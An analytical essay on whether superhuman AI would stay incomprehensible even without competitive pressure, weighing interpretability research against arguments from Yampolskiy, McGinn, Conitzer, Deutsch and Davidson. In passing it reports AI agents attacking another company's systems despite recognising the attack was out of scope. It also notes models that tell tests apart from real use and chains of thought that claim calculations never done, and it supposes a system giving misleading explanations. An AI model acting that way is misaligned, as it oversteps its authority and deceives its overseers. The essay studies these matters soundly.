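# Whether superhuman AI would be incomprehensible even without competitive pressure

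## What it means to understand an AI system, and what the question asks

The most capable AI systems in use today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers that a computer has adjusted little by little until they do well on examples. The companies that build these systems can describe the adjustment procedure completely but can explain only fragments of what the finished network does with its numbers. A system is opaque when people cannot understand its workings, reasons or results, and neural networks are the standard example.

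There are two common explanations for why superhuman AI would be incomprehensible. One is that developers race each other, and research on understanding AI cannot keep up. The other is that a machine far beyond human ability would also be beyond human understanding, however slowly people built it. Slowing down would help a great deal if the first is right, but would mostly delay the problem if the second is. To choose between them, we have to be fairly careful about what "understand" means and exactly what we remove when we imagine there is no race.

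### How a network comes to do what it does

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts neural networks with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because somebody programmed it to. Nobody programs a neural network this way. A network consists of layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. The connection strengths are called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

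At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. To train a language model, developers give it a stretch of text, have it predict the next word, and measure how wrong the prediction was with a single number, the loss *L*. Calculus then gives, for every weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the computer makes that change:

*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

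where *η* is a small step size. Then comes the next example. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the weights with other signals, such as people's preferences between answers, or an automatic check that a piece of mathematics or code is correct.

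So the builders choose the data, the rule above and the arrangement of the layers, and applying the rule repeatedly produces the weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes the same distinction between the rules of training, which the company designs, and the specific behaviours, which it does not. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind*. Amodei lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the brain as other things that people understand in principle but not in detail.

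People inside the companies can look up every weight in a network and record every activation, the number a unit passes on while the network processes a particular input. Activations change with every word, while weights stay fixed once training ends. Secrecy therefore isn't what makes these systems hard for insiders to understand. *On optimism for interpretability*, from Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability methods, emphasizes this complete access. It argues that everything is there to observe, but researchers don't yet know how to look.

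Much of the research inside networks looks for representations, which are patterns of activity that track some distinction and affect what the network does. It is harder to show that a pattern affects the network's behavior than that it tracks something. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment that tests for such an effect. Researchers gave a Claude model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity that they had already matched to the word "rabbit", and the line ended in "rabbit". When they subtracted that pattern, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. If the pattern had merely accompanied talk of rabbits, removing it would have changed nothing. When they inserted the pattern for "green", the line ended in "green".

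Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares it to a natural science because its practitioners observe, conjecture and refute, although the networks they study are made by people.

Recent "reasoning" models also produce something much easier to read, a chain of thought, which is text the model writes for itself before it answers. It is mostly in plain language and can be very informative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a passage that investigators later found in one agent's reasoning. The agent recognized that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should carry on because the task was impossible and the other agents were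 doing it.

But the text a model writes may not match its computation. When Anthropic's researchers gave a model a cosine it could not easily compute, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but they found no trace of one inside the model. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chains of thought, partly because newer models do more without writing anything down.

### Four things one might understand

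"We don't understand these systems" can mean at least four things.

- The mechanism: how weights and activations turn an input into an output.
- The reasons for one decision: why this answer and not another.
- The knowledge the system has found, meaning regularities in the world that training has captured and that people may not have. Amodei mentions networks that predict DNA and protein sequence data well, through patterns that are often hard for people to understand and that give them no biological insight.
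- Its likely behaviour, including in situations that nobody has tried. Testing gives some of this, though Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes good conduct in a test weaker evidence than it looks.

These four kinds of understanding are distinct, so someone who understands a system's mechanism may still lack the others. Chess engines are a good example, because people have had superhuman ones for years and have studied them closely.

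People can predict some of an AI system's behaviour without understanding the system. Anyone who plays a top chess engine can predict the result without any insight into the engine's mechanism, the reasons for its moves or chess itself. Stockfish's developers, for example, describe version 18 as stronger than any human, even on old hardware. Predicting the engine's moves is harder, since a person who could do that reliably could play just as well.

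A person can also know the reasons for a move without understanding the network that chose it. Suppose an engine plays a move that forces checkmate in two. It can print the line of play, and a beginner who knows the rules can go through the opponent's replies and see that every one of them loses. This gives the beginner the whole reason for the move but no knowledge of the network. It is also a case of verification, which means establishing that a result is correct. The same kind of printout is much less useful for a quiet move in the middle of the game. Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second on the best machines, and the printout reduces that search to a number and a sample line. These are good evidence that the engine rates the move highly, but they show little about why.

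The mechanism is the most surprising case. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network that its developers trained on games the program played against itself. They adjusted the network until its move preferences matched those of a search procedure that had tried out continuations from each position. The developers did not program look-ahead into the network. Yet *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that in some positions the network represents its own future moves, and that these representations influence the move it chooses. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect up to seven moves ahead. Interpretability researchers hope to make similar discoveries about the mechanisms of language models.

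Knowing a network's algorithm does not always let a person predict its move, even in a chess position with a single winning line. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions where that prediction fails. They ran the activations after each of the network's 15 layers directly through the final output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at that depth. Often the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the end. Under the same selection criteria, they counted 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it "forgot" in this way. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

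Look-ahead still worked in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, they found that the network still represented the future moves and that these still affected its output. Later layers, however, favoured safe play, and most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the preference for safe play, the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. Knowing how the developers trained the network would not have helped with the prediction either, because the training target in these positions puts almost all its weight on the winning move.

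The result concerns the network alone, whereas Leela normally combines the network with a search. The researchers also knew of only one mechanism at first and found another later. Someone with a complete account of the mechanism would presumably have predicted the behaviour correctly. But people have only partial accounts of large networks, and a partial account can be true and still give a wrong forecast.

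This work taught people little about chess. Researchers learned something about networks by finding look-ahead in one, but human players already look ahead. Conversely, a grandmaster could learn a new chess idea from an engine's games without examining its network.

### Rivalry, and the plain wish for capable systems

Competitive pressure is the penalty a developer suffers, relative to rivals, for going slower or accepting weaker systems. For example, a company that spends a year studying its model might lose its customers to a competitor in the meantime. A company with no competitor would still lose a year's use of the next model, but that loss comes from waiting and is not competitive pressure.

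Governments face competitive pressure too. Amodei expects that if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, the incentives will make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He argues that if the United States had a lead of a year or two, it could use part of that time to get interpretability working first.

In practice, the motives are mixed. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, which is a competitive motive. He also hopes for new therapies and material abundance, which a sole developer would want just as much. His strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against the dangers of other AI. That need would mostly disappear if nobody else were building AI, so it counts as competitive pressure even though it isn't about market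 share.

The distinction matters because people often use "the race" to mean both. Suppose a single world laboratory, with no rivals, could understand its current system after thirty years of work, but believed that the next system would cure cancer. If it built the next system without waiting, people would be left with a system they did not understand, for reasons other than competition.

### The counterfactual test

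A thought experiment helps separate the effects of a system's capability from those of competitive pressure. If the system were just as capable, but there were no rivals and unlimited time to study it, would people come to understand it?

An AI system's opacity is intrinsic if it would remain with no rivals, ample time and the best available effort, and contingent if more time, money or different design choices would remove it. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that it took a few hours of human work to understand the circuits their method found behind a prompt of only tens of words. Taken alone, that obstacle is contingent, because the test for intrinsic opacity allows unlimited time.

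The clause about capability means that a readable design counts only if it can do the same things as the powerful system. Without that clause, a developer with no rivals could pass the test by building a weaker system that people can follow, which may well be wise but answers a different question. People must also hold the understanding themselves, perhaps spread over many specialists who each understand a part. They may use any instruments, including other AI systems, but it is not enough for a second machine to understand the first. "Understanding" must also refer to one of the four things above, because the test could easily give one result for a system's behaviour and another for the knowledge it has found.

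A "yes" does not by itself show that competition is to blame, because the test assumes that the single world laboratory is patient as well as free of rivals. That conclusion also requires that developers without rivals would use the extra time to understand their systems.

Three answers are possible. The first is that competition is the binding cause, meaning that removing it would by itself let people understand superhuman AI. On this view, the obstacles to understanding can be overcome, but competition stops people from overcoming them.

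The second is that competition only hastens what would happen anyway. An incomprehensible system arrives in, say, 2030 with a race and 2060 without one, and people understand it equally badly in both cases. The thirty-year delay may still be valuable for other reasons.

The third answer is that either cause would be enough by itself. People could not understand the system however long they took, and the race would have kept them from understanding even a system within their reach. The test gives "no" for both this answer and the second, so distinguishing them requires the opposite thought experiment, in which the rivals still compete but the system is within human reach. The question is then whether anyone would take the time to understand it. If the third answer is right, overcoming the intrinsic difficulty would not lead to understanding unless the race also ended.

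Nobody can run any of these experiments, so the evidence has to come from things that resemble parts of them, such as games, proofs and brains. People have had time to study these, and the pressure was weaker or of a different kind.

The answer also depends on how capable the system is. In this report, a system is somewhat above human level if it beats the best person at a task but a large team of experts with years to spend could still match its work. It is far above human level if no team could, in any amount of time. The line is blurry, and a real system will fall on different sides of it for different tasks. An answer for one level may not hold for the other. Patient study might be enough to understand a system somewhat above human level but not one far above it, for instance because some truths need concepts that a human mind cannot form whatever help it gets, a condition called cognitive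 closure. Conversely, a proof that far-superhuman systems must be opaque would not settle whether people could understand the systems that come before them, given a few more years to try.

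## The case that superhuman AI would be incomprehensible under any conditions

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) attempts to prove that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations the systems could give. Other writers reach similar conclusions from the finite capacity of the brain, or from the idea that each kind of mind can form only certain concepts. None of these arguments depends on competition or time pressure, so if they are sound, the limits would remain even if a single world laboratory developed AI without rivals or deadlines.

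### Yampolskiy's two claims

Unexplainability means that some decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Yampolskiy is concerned with a superintelligent system working in new and unrestricted domains, and he grants that a program for noughts and crosses is perfectly explainable. His example is a lender's neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to approve or refuse a loan. An explanation that included all hundred facts and every weight would just be a copy of the network, which people could not understand. People could follow an explanation that gave only the two most important facts, but it would leave out the other 98, which also contributed, and the two alone might have led to a different decision.

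To get from an awkward case to an impossibility, he treats explanation as lossless compression, which means shortening a message so that a reader can still recover the original exactly. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. One can write any decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string of *N* binary digits. There are 2ᴺ such strings, but the number of shorter ones is only

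1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ − 1

so no method can give every string its own shorter version. Some strings have none, and the decisions they stand for have no explanation of the required kind. An AI system could avoid the problem by making only decisions that it can explain. Yampolskiy replies that it would then sometimes pass over the best decision, which may be unsafe in itself.

The counting is correct, and the result is stronger than he needs, since fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by eleven digits or more. But it applies to strings picked at random, and a trained network is very different from a random string. Training fits the weights to regularities in the data, and regularities make compression possible. The count shows that unexplainable decisions could exist, but not that any AI system would make one. It also doesn't show that an incompressible string would be too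 long for people to learn, since they memorize random telephone numbers, which have no shorter version either.

Yampolskiy calls an AI incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions it makes. The ideal explanation, in his view, is a proof that the decision is correct, like a chess engine's printout of a forced checkmate. But proofs can be any length, and some are too long for anyone to survey. One can in principle turn any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, which a person could read line by line without understanding it.

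He also argues that the gap in ability between a superintelligence and the cleverest adult may be wider than the gap between an adult and a small child. Adults who explain to a child where babies come from simplify heavily or make something up. He expects a barrier to understanding any concept that needs an IQ above 250, because nobody has tested that high. I put little weight on that figure, since an IQ score ranks people against one another and does not measure how much thinking a concept requires.

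Yampolskiy also draws on the theory of computation, in which simple machines provably cannot recognise some patterns that machines with better memories can. He compares people, who hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that holds a trillion, and concludes that in practice people belong to a lower class. He concedes that with infinite time they would belong to the same one. That is a fairly large concession here, because the test for intrinsic opacity allows ample, though not infinite, time. A laboratory with a century to study an AI is in a very different position from a customer reading a screen.

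The other step uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He acknowledges that the mapping may not preserve meaning. A more basic problem is that any decision a computer has made is the result of a finite calculation, and anyone can prove that the calculation gives this result by running it again. Gödel's theorem could at most affect the claim that the decision was good.

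### More than a person can hold

The strongest part of Yampolskiy's case is the argument about length, which needs no theorem. Suppose the shortest fully accurate account of a decision has length *L*, and a person can take in at most *C*. If *L* is greater than *C*, every account the person can take in leaves something out. Better teaching will not help, because no fully accurate account is shorter than *L*.

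Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that an explanation must leave things out to be useful. He recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless. He also cites the developers of LIME, a tool that estimates which words or pixels mattered most to a model's answer. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and that it is unreasonable to expect a user to comprehend a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.

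The strength of this argument depends on how long the shortest accurate account of a network's mechanism is, compared with how much a person can take in. Someone who read one weight a second, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 95 years to read a billion weights, and the largest models have far more than that. If the shortest accurate account is anywhere near as long as the list of weights, nobody will ever take it in. No one knows whether it is that long.

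*C* is also hard to pin down. The figure of seven items is for what a person can keep in mind at once. People understand much longer things, such as a legal code or the design of an aircraft, by studying them one part at a time and dividing the parts among specialists. Capacity rules out understanding only when the account can't be divided into parts of a manageable size. In the lender's network, if each of the hundred facts adds its own amount to a score, a clerk can go through them one by one. But if the effect of each fact depends on all the others, even a hundred yes-or-no facts have about 10³⁰ combinations, and studying each fact separately would teach the clerk almost nothing.

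A researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, has tried to derive a limit of this kind from physics. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least *k*·*T*·ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. A brain or computer with a power supply *P* can therefore erase only so many bits in a time Δ*t*. Li then sets a limit *B* on the complexity of any single step of thought:

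*K*(step) ≤ *B* ≈ *P* · Δ*t* / (*k* · *T* · ln 2)

Here *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Li calls the set of steps that fit under an agent's limit its Intelligence Horizon. A superintelligence with a much larger *B* could know in a single step how a trillion molecules will flow, while a person could only watch the process or simulate it. To understand a decision beyond the human horizon, a person would have to break it into steps that each fit under the human limit. If the strategy behind the decision is irreducible, this can't be done, and people could confirm that the strategy works without ever knowing why. Li concludes that as a system's predictions approach the best its environment allows, its interpretability to a fixed observer must strictly decrease.

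Several of these steps are assumptions. Li writes in the abstract of proving the limit, but introduces *B* as a postulate and lists it as an axiom in the conclusion. *B* does not follow from Landauer's principle, because the principle limits how many bits an agent erases, while *K* measures the length of the shortest possible description. A very short program can run for years and erase bits the whole time.

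The limit is also far too high to support Li's argument. Li puts the human scale at 20 watts. At body temperature, the formula then allows about 7 × 10²¹ bits for a step lasting one second. A network of a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so by this formula a person could absorb some 400 million such networks every second. People cannot do this, so the limit that matters must come from how brains work, not from thermodynamics.

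Li also only supposes irreducibility, introducing it with "if", and does not identify a strategy that is irreducible. The main example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as the decisive turn in the game. Because experts did come to recognise its importance, the move is at best weak evidence that the reasons for it are entirely beyond human understanding.

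Other parts of Li's theory suggest instead that people could understand a superintelligence. Li argues that every bounded mind has to model the world in separate, reusable parts because it can't handle the whole at once. The world can be modeled this way. For example, one can predict how a gas will expand without following a single molecule. A superintelligence is also bounded, so it too should think in separable parts, which people could study one at a time. But Li's theory is compatible with either outcome, because the parts only have to be small enough for the superintelligence, and any one of them might still be too big for a human.

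### Minds that cannot form the concept

Cognitive closure is a more radical reason than limited capacity to think opacity is intrinsic, because notebooks, colleagues and time all raise a person's capacity but would not help against closure. The term comes from the philosopher McGinn's paper on consciousness, *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if its concepts cannot reach it. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and people grasp things that a monkey cannot, presumably including electrons, which are real whether or not monkeys can grasp them. McGinn sees no reason to assume that humans, unlike other animals, can grasp every true theory.

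The idea has a long history. John Locke thought that people could never attain a true science of matter. In the twentieth century, Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they cannot, and Thomas Nagel argued that there may be properties people can never conceive. Jerry Fodor, who held a similar view, wrote in the London Review of Books that, on McGinn's account, people are either not smart enough for the problem of consciousness or smart in the wrong way. If people can be smart in the wrong way, a machine's concepts might be closed to them even where the machine is no cleverer than they are.

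A mind that is closed to certain ideas can sometimes tell that it is missing something. McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. It could never conceive of atoms or explain anything that depends on them, but it might well remain permanently puzzled by the physical world. However, puzzlement is poor evidence of closure. Locke was puzzled by matter, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong about physics.

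McGinn treats the general claim only as a possibility. He then argues for closure in the case of consciousness, arguing that introspection cannot reveal how experience depends on the brain. That argument does not apply to AI. Applying closure to a superhuman system requires the further premise that the system would rely on concepts people cannot form, and whether it would is partly an empirical question about what networks contain.

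Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might have the true theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively. Quantum mechanics is their example of the second, milder failure. Physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe particles accurately, though a particle in two places at once makes no intuitive sense to anyone. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's evidence, mostly philosophers' bewilderment, shows only a lack of intuitive grasp. They add that this does not prove that humans can understand everything.

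Another reply is that tools extend human abilities. An article in The Conversation points out that people cannot see ultraviolet light or feel gravitational waves but can detect both with instruments. *The end of science?* (2020) extends this point to aids for thinking and argues that people can combine such aids without limit. Anyone who claims that a mystery is permanent should therefore have to show that no combination of aids would bring a solution closer.

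I find these replies convincing against McGinn's confidence about consciousness but less convincing for AI. Physicists can grasp quantum theory without picturing it because its equations are short. If the true theory of an AI system's decision ran to a billion terms that did not simplify, people could store it on a disk but not understand it. If another AI system could handle those terms, it might understand the theory while people still did not.

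### Conitzer's ants

Nobody can give a direct example of a thought that no human could have, so the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy in which ants stand in for humans and humans stand in for superhuman AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow gained the power to make humans serve them, and asks what they could sensibly tell the humans to do. His subject is alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. He assumes that the humans obey, so the only remaining difficulty is that the ants must express their wishes in ant concepts.

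He tells the story in seven short memoirs by the human servants. At first the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease strikes, the humans don't know what to do, because nobody gave them a reason to study the world. In another memoir the humans may act freely and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside the ant colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and they cannot understand it afterwards because they have no way to form the concept of an anteater farm.

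Tighter rules prevent the farms but waste most of what the humans could do. If the humans may study but must act only in familiar ways, they identify a deadly fungus and then go on building bridges. If they may only give information, they tell the ants where food and predators are but fail completely to explain infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they steer infected ants away from the nest, though they could have made an antifungal drug. The rules are looser again in later memoirs. In one, the humans fill other planets with laboratories for defending anthills that they must never alter. In the last, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides to send some ants off at nearly the speed of light.

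Failing to instruct a system is different from failing to understand it, but the ants fail at both because ants have no way to describe the things that matter most. The memoirs also make cognitive closure easier to take seriously than McGinn's electron example does, because the ants die of the fungus, while a monkey loses little by never learning about electrons.

The weak point is the size of the gap between AI and people, which Conitzer acknowledges is an assumption. He discusses the alternative that AI will end up only somewhat beyond people, so that a gifted person could nearly match its grasp of any one topic after a lifetime of study, or a few generations could get there together. People could then still take a useful part in decisions. He doubts this because it requires that nothing significant lies beyond what humans can learn, and he points to quantum physics, which people still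 don't understand well intuitively after a century. Vlerick and Boudry use the same example to show how much people can know without intuition, and I think their argument is stronger. Ants, unlike people, also have no language in which to ask a follow-up question, and some thinkers hold that any creature able to follow explanations in general can follow them all. Conitzer still thinks a long period of reflection might lead to reasonably good solutions if people can avoid a race to superintelligence.

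### Whether the missing part matters

Yampolskiy requires explanations to be 100% accurate, a standard no human science meets. Engineers, for example, predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume and ignore the individual molecules. Yampolskiy also observes that people cannot explain how they recognise faces, and takes this as a sign that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. It could equally be a sign that his standard is too strict, since people understand one another well enough to run hospitals and courts.

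A better test is whether the part left out could change the answer to the question somebody is asking. Suppose, to simplify the loan example, that each fact adds to or subtracts from a score, and that the lender approves everyone above a threshold *t*. Let *S* be the score from the two facts in the explanation, and let *R* be the most that the other 98 could add or subtract between them. The short explanation is sufficient when

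|*S* − *t*| > *R*

If the two facts put an applicant 10 points above the threshold and the other 98 can move the score by at most 6, those 98 cannot change the decision. The applicant then knows the whole reason for it from 2% of the inputs. If the other facts can move the score by 15, the explanation may be seriously misleading. Judging whether the explanation is adequate requires knowing *R*, but not understanding the 98 facts. It also depends on what the explanation is for. An effect too small to change one applicant's result could still add up to discrimination across a hundred thousand applicants, which would matter to a regulator.

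Yampolskiy objects that "there is a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". I think this is often false for a loan decision, but it is much more plausible for a system that has aims of its own. He argues that an advanced AI system could produce highly believable false explanations and fit them to each person's mental limits. People can safely ignore the individual molecules in a gas because their motions average out and nobody is arranging them to spoil the prediction. A hostile system could arrange the details people ignore so that their predictions fail. It could do this without lying, just as a person could truthfully tell an ant, "We kill the anteaters that come near your nest", which is short and simple enough for the ant to understand, without mentioning the farm.

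The objection does not depend on the system being hostile. People want a system far above human level largely because it will find options they would have missed, and those options may have effects that nobody would think to ask about. People estimate *R* from familiar cases, and such a system would often take them into unfamiliar ones. High average accuracy is not enough either, because an account that is right about a system in all but one of a billion situations is useless if the exception is the moment when the system acts against its users.

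This reply is strongest against explanations that the system itself provides. Researchers who study activations choose for themselves what to look at, and someone other than the lender can estimate *R*. But their accounts of a large network will be incomplete too, so they would have to establish that the unexplained part is harmless without understanding it. If the system were somewhat above human level, a team with years to work could go through that part piece by piece and look for trouble. If it were far above human level, they might not recognise trouble when they saw it.

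## The case that humans can understand whatever can be explained

Conitzer's comparison of people with ants fails if understanding has a threshold and people have already crossed it. David Deutsch, a physicist at the University of Oxford who helped found the theory of quantum computation, argues for such a threshold in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people are universal explainers, meaning they can understand anything that any mind can explain. If he is right, a superhuman AI could think faster and know more than people, but people could follow any of its explanations given enough time.

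### People as universal explainers

Deutsch starts from the universality of computation, a discovery he credits mainly to Alan Turing. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Deutsch gives the example of a washing machine in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Half a century ago its electronics could only run washing machines, but manufacturers now program a general-purpose chip for the job. Deutsch regards universality as a fact of physics, so he applies it to brains too. In *The Deutsch Files II*, he tells Naval (2024) that aliens' computers could differ from ours only in speed and memory.

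Deutsch's other main premise is that people can keep creating explanations on any subject. In the conversation with Walker, he imagines asking somebody in 1900 how to produce as much electricity as people would want by 2000. Nobody would have suggested using the uranium atom, and a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch infers that a mind with a fixed range of ideas must eventually stop making progress. People avoid this because they can guess at ideas outside the range they began with, then criticise the guesses.

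In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. Explanations consist of information, and a mind can process information only by computing.
2. Human brains are universal, so with enough memory and time they can run any program that another mind can run.
3. People can create new explanations in any subject.
4. Therefore people can understand anything that any mind can explain.

The obvious objection is based on the limits of animal minds. *The Beginning of Infinity* discusses a version from the biologists J. B. S. Haldane and Richard Dawkins. According to the book notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, this version holds that human senses cannot detect neutrinos or quasars, and "there is no reason to expect our brains to understand them". In *Surviving the Cosmos*, Harris (2016) suggests to Deutsch that a superintelligent alien might have no more success teaching people than a person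 would have teaching quantum computation to a chicken.

Deutsch replies that a chicken's neurons are probably about as fast as a person's, but that it has too little memory and does not know how to learn a language. A chimpanzee's brain may well be big enough, and he guesses that if surgeons could implant the right ideas in it, the chimpanzee would create knowledge as people do. On this account, chimpanzees differ from people mainly because they lack a program, and aliens have no further program that people lack. Aliens could still have more speed and memory, but people have been adding to their own for thousands of years with language, writing and computers. Deutsch thinks that if an explanation took up a terabyte and a brain held only 100 gigabytes, people could in principle enlarge their brains.

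Deutsch has a separate answer to those who, like McGinn, think extra speed and memory would not remove the obstacle. In a passage quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he calls this view "just another claim that the world is not explicable" and equates it with an appeal to the supernatural. That seems too quick. McGinn claims that one natural mind might be able to grasp a theory that another cannot, which involves nothing supernatural. To rule this out, Deutsch has to rely on the second step above and on the assumption that running the right program is enough for understanding.

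A commenter on the same post disputes that assumption. As a small child, the commenter could have learned every basic operation of arithmetic and logic, and so performed any computation, but would have had "no idea why he'd be doing any of it". An adult who worked through Yampolskiy's enormous tree of "if" statements would be in the same position. Deutsch could reply that understanding is itself a computation, so some other program would produce it, and the person should run that one. Even if this is right, universality shows only that the program exists, not how to find it or whether it would fit in a human brain.

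Deutsch's own view of history makes this gap look serious. Harris asks him to imagine a world in which nobody could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch answers that this was true for almost all of human existence, because people had the capacity for science but their culture prevented them from using it. Deutsch (2019) describes "hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis". If universal explainers can go that long without explaining much, a laboratory staffed by them might study its AI for a century and still not understand it.

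The argument also applies only to things that have an explanation. Suppose a computer checks every possible continuation of a chess ending and finds that one side can force a win, and no shorter reason exists. The computer has no insight that people lack, so this example doesn't count against Deutsch. But a system that relied on many such results would still be opaque under the definition in this report.

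### A language that nobody could translate

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued against wholly alien concepts without relying on physics. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) treats a conceptual scheme, or system of concepts, as a set of languages that can be translated into one another. If a mind's concepts were entirely foreign to people, then no significant range of sentences in its language could be translated into a human one. Davidson asks what could show that such a language existed.

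If people cannot interpret any of a creature's sounds, they have little reason to think the sounds are speech. Speech requires detailed beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify those beliefs without translating what the creature says. Davidson agrees with this argument but thinks that, stated baldly, it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He therefore looks for another way to recognise a foreign conceptual scheme, and arrives at the test that it must be largely true but not translatable.

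He then uses a result from the logician Alfred Tarski to show that the test fails. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language has to give, for each sentence *s*, a statement of this form:

*s* is true if and only if *p*

In the formula "*s* is true if and only if *p*", *p* is a translation of *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that people do not understand truth in a language independently of translation, so nobody could establish that a language was both largely true and completely untranslatable.

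An interpreter might offer a way around this. Suppose people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people cannot translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how people would know that a Saturnian was translating, since they might have misunderstood the Saturnian's claim to be doing so. This argument is weaker than the rest of his case. If Saturnians who had listened to Plutonians could reliably predict where Plutonian ships would go next, people would have good evidence that Plutonian carried information, even if they couldn't translate it. An AI system that people could understand might give similar evidence about one they couldn't.

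Davidson accepts that translation can partly fail. He says one language may have simple terms that nothing in another matches, and that such failures make sense when they are local and most translation succeeds. His example of ordinary interpretation is a companion who calls a passing ketch a "yawl". Both are two-masted sailing boats, and if the companion can see well, the most likely explanation is that he uses the word differently. One can work this out only by assuming that most of his other beliefs are right. Davidson calls this assumption charity and argues that interpreters have no choice but to make it. Avramides still defends this view in *Charity Goes Deep* (2025).

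He does deny that partial failures of translation could show that someone's concepts are radically different, because nothing forces the interpreter to attribute them to different concepts rather than different beliefs. But he also refuses to conclude that all speakers share a single conceptual scheme.

For AI, the partial case matters more. Suppose a medical system and a doctor agree on thousands of statements about a patient, but the system bases its treatment on a pattern in the blood tests that humans have no term for. Davidson's argument allows for this and leaves open whether the doctor could learn the term. The doctor could miss the reason for the treatment even while sharing most of the system's concepts. People could still get evidence that the system knows something, without relying on what it says, by seeing whether its patients recover.

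### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system may do well with some of the many kinds of goal and environment and badly with others. One could weight them all and compute a score, but another equally reasonable set of weights would give a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore reject the picture suggested by talk of a system "far above human level", in which intelligence is a height and explanations get harder to follow as the gap grows.

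They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make. If so, people might be able to understand a system in one domain but not in another. A system might be far better than any team of experts at designing proteins but only slightly better than a good lawyer at drafting contracts. The lawyer would have a reasonable chance of understanding the contracts, even if biologists couldn't understand the proteins.

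The domain may also limit how hard the best solution is to understand. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is easy to follow because the game is so small. In city planning, part of the task is to design streets that residents can navigate, so an incomprehensible street plan would be a bad one. Even a planner of unlimited ability might therefore produce readable plans. However, this limit applies only to the finished plan, and residents could find their way around the city without knowing why the planner chose that plan over the alternatives.

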